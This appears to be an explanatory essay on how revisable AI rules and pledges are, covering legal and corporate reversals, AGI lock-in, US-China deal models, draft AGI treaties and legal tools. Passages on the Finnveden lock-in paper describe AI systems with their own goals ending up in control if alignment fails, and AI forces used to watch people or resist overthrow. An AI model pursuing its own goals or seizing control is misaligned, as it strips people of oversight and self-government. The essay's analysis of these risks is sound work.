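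On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for some of the steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, but the dates make the accord easier to test than OpenAI's pledge, since outsiders can ask in January who the auditors are.

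### Who could have punished a breach

Biden's reporting rules had the force of law, and wilful violations could lead to a fine or prison. In the European Union, breaches of the high-risk duties can cost a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Colorado's attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 for each violation of the original Act. The replacement gives him the same power, but in many cases a company will first have 60 days to fix the problem, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

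These penalties could deter companies from breaking the rules, but they could not stop a president from revoking an order or a legislature from postponing a law. The European and Colorado duties changed before they applied, so regulators had no chance to enforce them and build a record that might have won the rules some support.

A company can rewrite its own pledges. Anthropic changed the policy that contained its promise to pause, so it did not have to break the promise. Customers, investors and employees can still punish a company for such a change, but only if they see it as a broken promise and care enough to leave.

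Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. The FTC can bring cases over deceptive statements, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord. It is already investigating several AI companies on other grounds. But since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will, so an administration that wanted to overlook a breach could probably prevent a case.

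Companies also face some legal risk if they keep such promises together. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and competitors who coordinate can violate antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring. A company that will pause only if its rivals do has good reason to want an agreement with them, but these lawsuits make signing one riskier.

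### Weak barriers or strong lobbying

Most of the changes in the table loosened a rule or removed a promise. If weak barriers were the only cause, new majorities should also have quickly tightened many existing rules. The European bans and November's chip rule are examples of tightening, but such changes are fewer and mostly smaller than those that loosened rules. Companies have lobbied hard for relief. In July 2025 more than 40 European businesses asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, then proposed its own delay four months later.

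Lobbying does not always work. Technology companies wanted a single national standard, but the Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously. When their trade association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, he signed it anyway. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Because companies have often failed to stop new rules, their influence alone is less likely to explain why old ones were loosened. Some early rules may have been badly designed, as Rodriguez partly admits about his own.

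The cases are also less independent than they look in a table. The same change of president led to the end of the Biden order and the chip export limits, and to the order against state laws. Duties that continue unchanged, such as the European ones for general-purpose models, get less news coverage than reversals and are easy to leave out of such a list. Where a rule or pledge has not changed, opponents have seldom had time to try to reverse it.

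The European high-risk duties will provide a better test when they fall due in December 2027. The omnibus requires the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time. If they are ready and legislators still postpone the duties, the official explanation for the first delay will look less convincing, and companies will appear to have had more influence. If the duties take effect, companies will start spending money to comply, and some may then oppose a repeal that would help competitors who had waited.

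## Could a regime for advanced AI be revised once in place?

The AI rules and pledges of the past three years were easy to undo because they depended on people who could change their minds or leave office. Stronger rules have the same weakness. In 1935 the Supreme Court protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired by the president without cause, and in 2026 a Court with none of the same justices ended that protection.

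Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked what would happen if AI systems took over interpreting and enforcing rules. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursued almost any goal they chose for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

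### How AI could keep an institution faithful

An institution of this kind would first have to preserve its goal. Written rules do this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote them what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI system could learn the founders' views in great detail, and the institution could store the whole system and consult it about each new case. The institution could also keep several copies and correct any that no longer matched the rest. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a given year, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. This assumes that the failures are independent, so the copies would have to be far apart.

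The institution would also need staff who carried out the goal. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but if an AI system did their work, developers could test it in thousands of simulated situations and examine its internal workings. If it began to behave oddly, they could restore an earlier version.

Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with unchallenged military and economic power, which would let it build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the researchers expected the price to fall.

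Together, these abilities might remove the main causes that have brought down governments in the past.

| Past cause of change | Example | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Other states | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A dominant world institution would have no outside rival |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems need not age, and copies can replace lost ones |
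| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The institution could control inventions that threatened it |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI systems would do the soldiers' work |

Evidence is mixed on how much ending ageing would help regimes resist change. The economist Bryan Caplan considers leadership succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so an institution that only stopped its leaders from ageing would not last much longer than existing ones.

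Half of national constitutions last less than 19 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of ending of about 3.6 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of about 0.00007 per cent, roughly 50,000 times lower.

### What the argument depends on

Finnveden and colleagues consider the claims about preserving a goal and resisting attack solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to that goal. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. They think a dominant institution would find this problem easier to solve, because it could ban less careful competitors and take as long as it needed. But it would first have to become dominant, probably while competing with rivals who were in a hurry. If alignment fails, Finnveden and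 colleagues expect AI systems with their own goals to end up in control, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

A faithful system might also change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could run a fresh copy, without the same experiences, to judge whether a more experienced one had strayed from the original goal. This would prevent some corruption, but it could also prevent moral progress. Suppose that slave owners had created such an institution in 1750 to protect property. If a copy later concluded that enslaved people had rights, a fresh copy from 1750 would judge it corrupted and have it reset.

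The assumption of dominance matters most. Loyal AI judges with a perfect memory of the founders' wishes would not have saved Hungary's two-thirds laws, because Magyar's government had the votes to amend the constitution and could have switched the judges off. The judges could have protected the laws only if other AI systems had controlled the police and the army, with instructions to ignore parliament.

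The same methods could also protect people's ability to change the rules. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. For example, AI soldiers that refused to help a president cancel an election would make a constitution more secure without preventing voters from amending it. Whether advanced AI made rules harder to revise would therefore depend partly on what its designers told it to protect.

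Their definition of lock-in covers both outcomes. They call a feature of the future locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out. A society that had thought carefully about its values and was unlikely to change them would count as locked in, even if its members remained free to change them. The danger for revision is the narrower case where people want a change and cannot get it.

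### How quickly a fixed rule goes out of date

Rapid progress in AI also makes fixed rules less useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the proposed FRONTIER Act does, would therefore weaken quickly. After about two years, a developer could avoid the law by building an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, and after five years with less than one two-hundredth.

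Legislators could allow for a steady trend by lowering the threshold by two-thirds every year, but they could not do the same for sudden advances. Researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. In the inflation model, discretion was better than a fixed rule because of changes that the drafters could not write into the rule.

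A dominant institution could avoid this problem by stopping technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. An ordinary treaty organisation would not have this power. If its members could not agree on amendments, AI might help it enforce the treaty faithfully long after the treaty had stopped doing what they wanted.

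### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that waiting to make lasting agreements can make some good ones impossible, even if fast change seems a good reason to wait. Just as nobody can insure a house after it has burned down, two countries can insure each other against losing a race only while neither knows who will win.

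In the paper's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain control of almost everything. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both countries value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. If 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree to split the resources equally, each gets 5,000 units, fifty times that guaranteed amount.

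As one side becomes the favourite, it demands a larger share, which leaves less for the two sides to gain from a deal.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Suppose the two countries have even odds today, but next year's news will make one of them a 90 per cent favourite. If they wait until then to make a deal, the gain falls from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side is ahead. Forethought shows that waiting reduces the expected gain whatever the starting odds. It also argues that an early deal would lead to less concentrated power, which appeals to anyone unsure whose values should shape the future.

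The size of the gain depends heavily on the countries' attitudes to risk. If each valued resources by their square root, the gamble would be worth as much as a guaranteed 2,550 units. If each considered twice as many units exactly twice as good, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of the total, and neither country would accept an equal split. A leader who wanted to control the whole world might value resources in roughly this second way.

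The calculation also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there would not be enough for both. Early uncertainty makes a deal possible only if the governments recognise it. Countries outside the deal might object too, since they would have no say in how the two powers divided the future.

Enforcement is harder still. A country that became sure it could win everything would want to break the agreement, like the king who no longer needed his lenders, and would have little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. In the example, though, the promise does not have to be perfectly enforceable. A country that tried to seize everything and failed would end up with 1 unit, so on the logarithmic scale it should keep its 5,000 unless it thought the attempt had more than a 92.5 per cent chance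 of success. Each side therefore needs only a modest chance of defeating the other's attempt.

Forethought suggests several ways to maintain that chance. The two countries could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons. Each could install AI systems that would punish its own government for cheating, or together they could build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. But a country might develop the decisive technology in secret, and neither could easily verify what the other's systems would do. Leaders might also refuse to trust untested systems. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal would work but is more hopeful than not.

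### When renegotiation favours the stronger side

An agreement with an end date would be less risky for countries that do not yet know what they are giving up. Forethought considers a deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about twenty years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after thirty years, when governments would know more about the continent's resources.

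But one side may have become much stronger by then. Suppose the United States and China split everything equally for twenty years, after which the United States would have a 99 per cent chance of winning a renewed race. It would then demand at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units, leaving China at most 880. Both sides would foresee this and might spend the twenty years preparing for the next negotiation, and those preparations could destroy the original agreement.

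This objection applies to any rule that is easy to revise, because people with more power at the time of revision usually get more of what they want. A permanent agreement protects the weaker side from renegotiation only if somebody can enforce it. Otherwise, the stronger side will rewrite the terms even if the text forbids it.

Forethought also discusses private deals in which people might trade claims to future wealth before they understood what those claims were worth. In the 1990s, many Russians who received vouchers for shares in state property sold them almost at once for very little. To prevent similar mistakes, society could limit the share of future wealth that anyone may promise away, perhaps to 10 per cent. An impartial judge, possibly an AI system, could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.

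Such a cancellation rule would not let people escape a bet merely because they had lost it. It would also not favor the stronger party, as long as the judge remained independent. Courts already enforce similar limits on private contracts, but no court could make the United States or China accept such a ruling.

### A provisional treaty with weighted votes

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for countries that want to develop AGI together without first deciding how it will be governed in the long term. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began with interim rules. Member countries would need the project's permission to train the most advanced models outside it.

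MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than one government to use AGI to create a dictatorship, because each country would insist on limiting the others' power. A joint project could also build a large enough lead over competitors to slow down at dangerous moments. He expects the United States to join only if it keeps most of the control. Its partners might accept this as a temporary arrangement because otherwise the United States could build AGI without them.

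The interim terms would end five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If the project built AGI in 2030, members would need a permanent arrangement by 2035. If it took until 2042, they would have only three years. An expert committee could decide whether a system counted as AGI, which would give the committee some control over the deadline.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight would hold 15 per cent between them. The draft reserves 10 per cent for countries that follow the rules and offers the remaining 23 per cent for sale in stages. Votes depend on shares, so the United States could take ordinary decisions alone.

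Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need support from holders of another 14.7 per cent to pass one. It could block any proposal alone, since everyone else together would have only 48 per cent. The other eight founders would need allies with a little over 18 per cent to block a major decision. Without those allies, the United States could win a major vote even if all eight opposed it.

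Companies may buy some of the shares on sale, but their shares carry no votes. If the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares, every share a company buys increases the United States' voting power.

| Part of the 23% that countries buy | US share of the votes | Further shares the US needs for a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 23% | 52% | 14.7% |
| 11.5% | 58.8% | 7% |
| 1% | 66.7% | None |

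The United States would also control major decisions at the start. Before anyone bought the shares on sale, it would hold 52 of the 77 existing shares, just over two-thirds, even if all the reserved shares carried votes. It could then amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. If the rule instead counted all shares, company-owned shares would in effect count as votes against every proposal.

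MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes a safeguard against this. Major decisions would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four of America's partners could block a proposal. The draft treaty omits this requirement, although it may be the plan's most important limit on American power.

Neither version protects the partners if the United States refuses to agree on permanent terms. The draft sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it. If the interim rules continued, the United States could keep its majority by delaying. If they lapsed, the limits on training outside the project would lapse too, and members might start to race one another.

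America's partners would also have some other bargaining power. The project would put half of its computing capacity outside the United States and give every founder the means to shut down its data centres. If the technology allowed, it would also divide the encrypted files containing each model among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. These measures resemble the foreign ground stations that gave Intelsat's other members influence over the United States. They would be less effective if American engineers had learned enough to rebuild the system at home.

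A dominant member could also use the interim period to make itself harder to remove. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could start by securing itself for a few decades and use that time to extend its control. Five years might be long enough if AI progress accelerated sharply after AGI. A much earlier deadline would be safer for the partners, but it might leave members too little time to learn what the permanent rules should cover.

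### A ban until superintelligence is safe

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think no country or group of countries should build superintelligence yet, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system and that humanity might not survive a mistake. Even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be far higher than the risks governments accept from nuclear power. A treaty that waited for clear evidence of danger might come too late.

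Their draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is fewer than developers used for some models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone whose AI chips are together more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement also restricts research into better training methods, since these would gradually make the limits on computation useless.

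The agreement has no end date. All members can attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect only if every member of the Executive Council agrees. The Council would initially include only the United States and China. If China wanted to lift the ban and the United States did not, the ban would continue, regardless of what the other countries at the conference wanted.

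Scher and colleagues present the requirement that China and the United States both agree to changes as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. The head of the agreement's technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Suppose an unexpected discovery makes runs of 10²³ operations dangerous, and the head lowers the limit to that level. If either country objects, the old limit returns on the thirty-first day, even though it is no longer safe.

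A country that withdrew would no longer have a member's duties, but it would still be subject to the ban. It could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, the same test as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large collections of AI chips and the equipment to make more. After leaving, it would still face sanctions or even military attack if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

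Scher and colleagues intend the ban to last only while AI development is catastrophically dangerous. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. They would also want protection against misuse and a cautious international project to take over development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and each extra condition could delay the end of the ban. If there were five conditions, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being met within thirty years, the chance of meeting them all by then would be about 33 per cent.

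The evidence might also never satisfy the most cautious government. A good record with small models would not prove that the same methods worked on much more capable ones, and the ban would prevent researchers from training such models to find out. The treaty allows exceptions for safety tests, but the Council could veto them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these dangers to wide attention, has also worried about too much caution. In a 2023 interview with the British website UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die if medicine does not improve dramatically. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then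 pause briefly before using it fully.

His comparison gives most weight to people already alive. Someone who cares just as much about later generations would accept a longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, although a permanent ban would deprive those generations of the benefits too. In response to calls for a short pause, Scher and colleagues say that five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. They want an agreement that permits a long halt but lets leaders end it sooner if the problem turns out to be easier than expected. Under their voting rule, however, one leader's change of mind would not end it.

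An expiry date would create the opposite danger, that the ban might lapse too soon. Suppose the ban ran for five years at a time and both the United States and China had to renew it. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing each time, both would agree 64 per cent of the time, and the ban would have about a 26 per cent chance of surviving the three renewals needed to reach twenty years. People who think one failure could kill everyone will reasonably prefer the risk of a ban that lasts too long.

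The ban may also be more fragile than its text suggests. Scher and colleagues fear that a government could build superintelligence in secret, and that others might abandon the agreement on that suspicion. The ban would also have to survive decades of leadership changes in both countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it.

### Legal tools for unforeseen conditions

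Lawyers already write agreements for conditions nobody can predict. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe collected legal tools that might help agreements survive the changes advanced AI could bring. These tools let the parties settle some matters now and decide others once they know more, within limits they have already accepted.

One tool is an option, which gives its holder the right to do something later on terms fixed today. A small country could help fund an AGI project in return for the right to buy a certain amount of the project's computing capacity at a set price. The country could wait to see whether the capacity was useful, and it would not have to bargain again after the project had become powerful. This answers part of the objection to renegotiation, as long as the project honours the option.

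A treaty could also set a flexible standard, requiring "reasonable" precautions instead of listing tests that might be obsolete in two years. The duty would then keep up with the technology, but somebody would have to decide what was reasonable. The members could appoint an arbitrator to do this and to settle disputes that the drafters had not imagined. Contract law excuses people from promises that unforeseen events have made impossible to keep. A treaty could similarly suspend a duty to inspect chips if developers no longer needed chips of that kind.

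The members could also promise to renegotiate after a particular event. This is the most flexible tool, but it gives the least protection to a country that has become weaker. The treaty could protect that country better by fixing its minimum share beforehand and leaving only the remainder open to negotiation. In Forethought's example, China could accept new talks after twenty years if it was certain to keep at least 3,000 of the 10,000 units. Without that guarantee, it could expect no more than 880.

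All these tools work only if someone can enforce the result. A company usually obeys an arbitrator because a court can seize its property. If a state had a decisive lead in AI, there might be no one who could force it to comply, so legal drafting would help most when several countries could still do one another serious harm.

### One central body or several

MacAskill's project and the American-Chinese ban would each give one organisation a large share of the power to govern AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international organisations to weigh the advantages and risks of centralisation. A central body can be more efficient and have more political influence. But it may also be slow and brittle, and they warn that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than having many separate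 bodies.

Trade negotiations show how slow a large organisation can become. In 1947, about twenty countries completed the first round of world trade talks in less than a year. The round that began in 1986 involved more than 120 countries and took more than seven years. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of members explains only part of the difference.

Large bodies also face the difficulty that strict rules discourage countries from joining, while rules that everyone will accept may be too weak. Separate organisations can let a few willing countries adopt stricter rules, and governments can compare the results. If one organisation makes a serious mistake, the others need not repeat it. But developers and governments can also choose the organisation with the least demanding rules, and two organisations may impose conflicting duties.

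The choice partly depends on what the rules are meant to prevent. Several bodies could safely try different rules on how employers use AI to choose staff, because a bad rule in one place wouldn't harm the others and governments could correct it later. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one country outside the ban could endanger everyone, so it would be reckless to let different bodies try different rules there.

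Even a worldwide ban doesn't have to put every task in one organisation. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China each run their own checks as well as sharing information through the technical body, so a fault in one country's inspections would not automatically mislead the other. Changing the rules, however, requires both governments to agree, and no other body can act if they don't.
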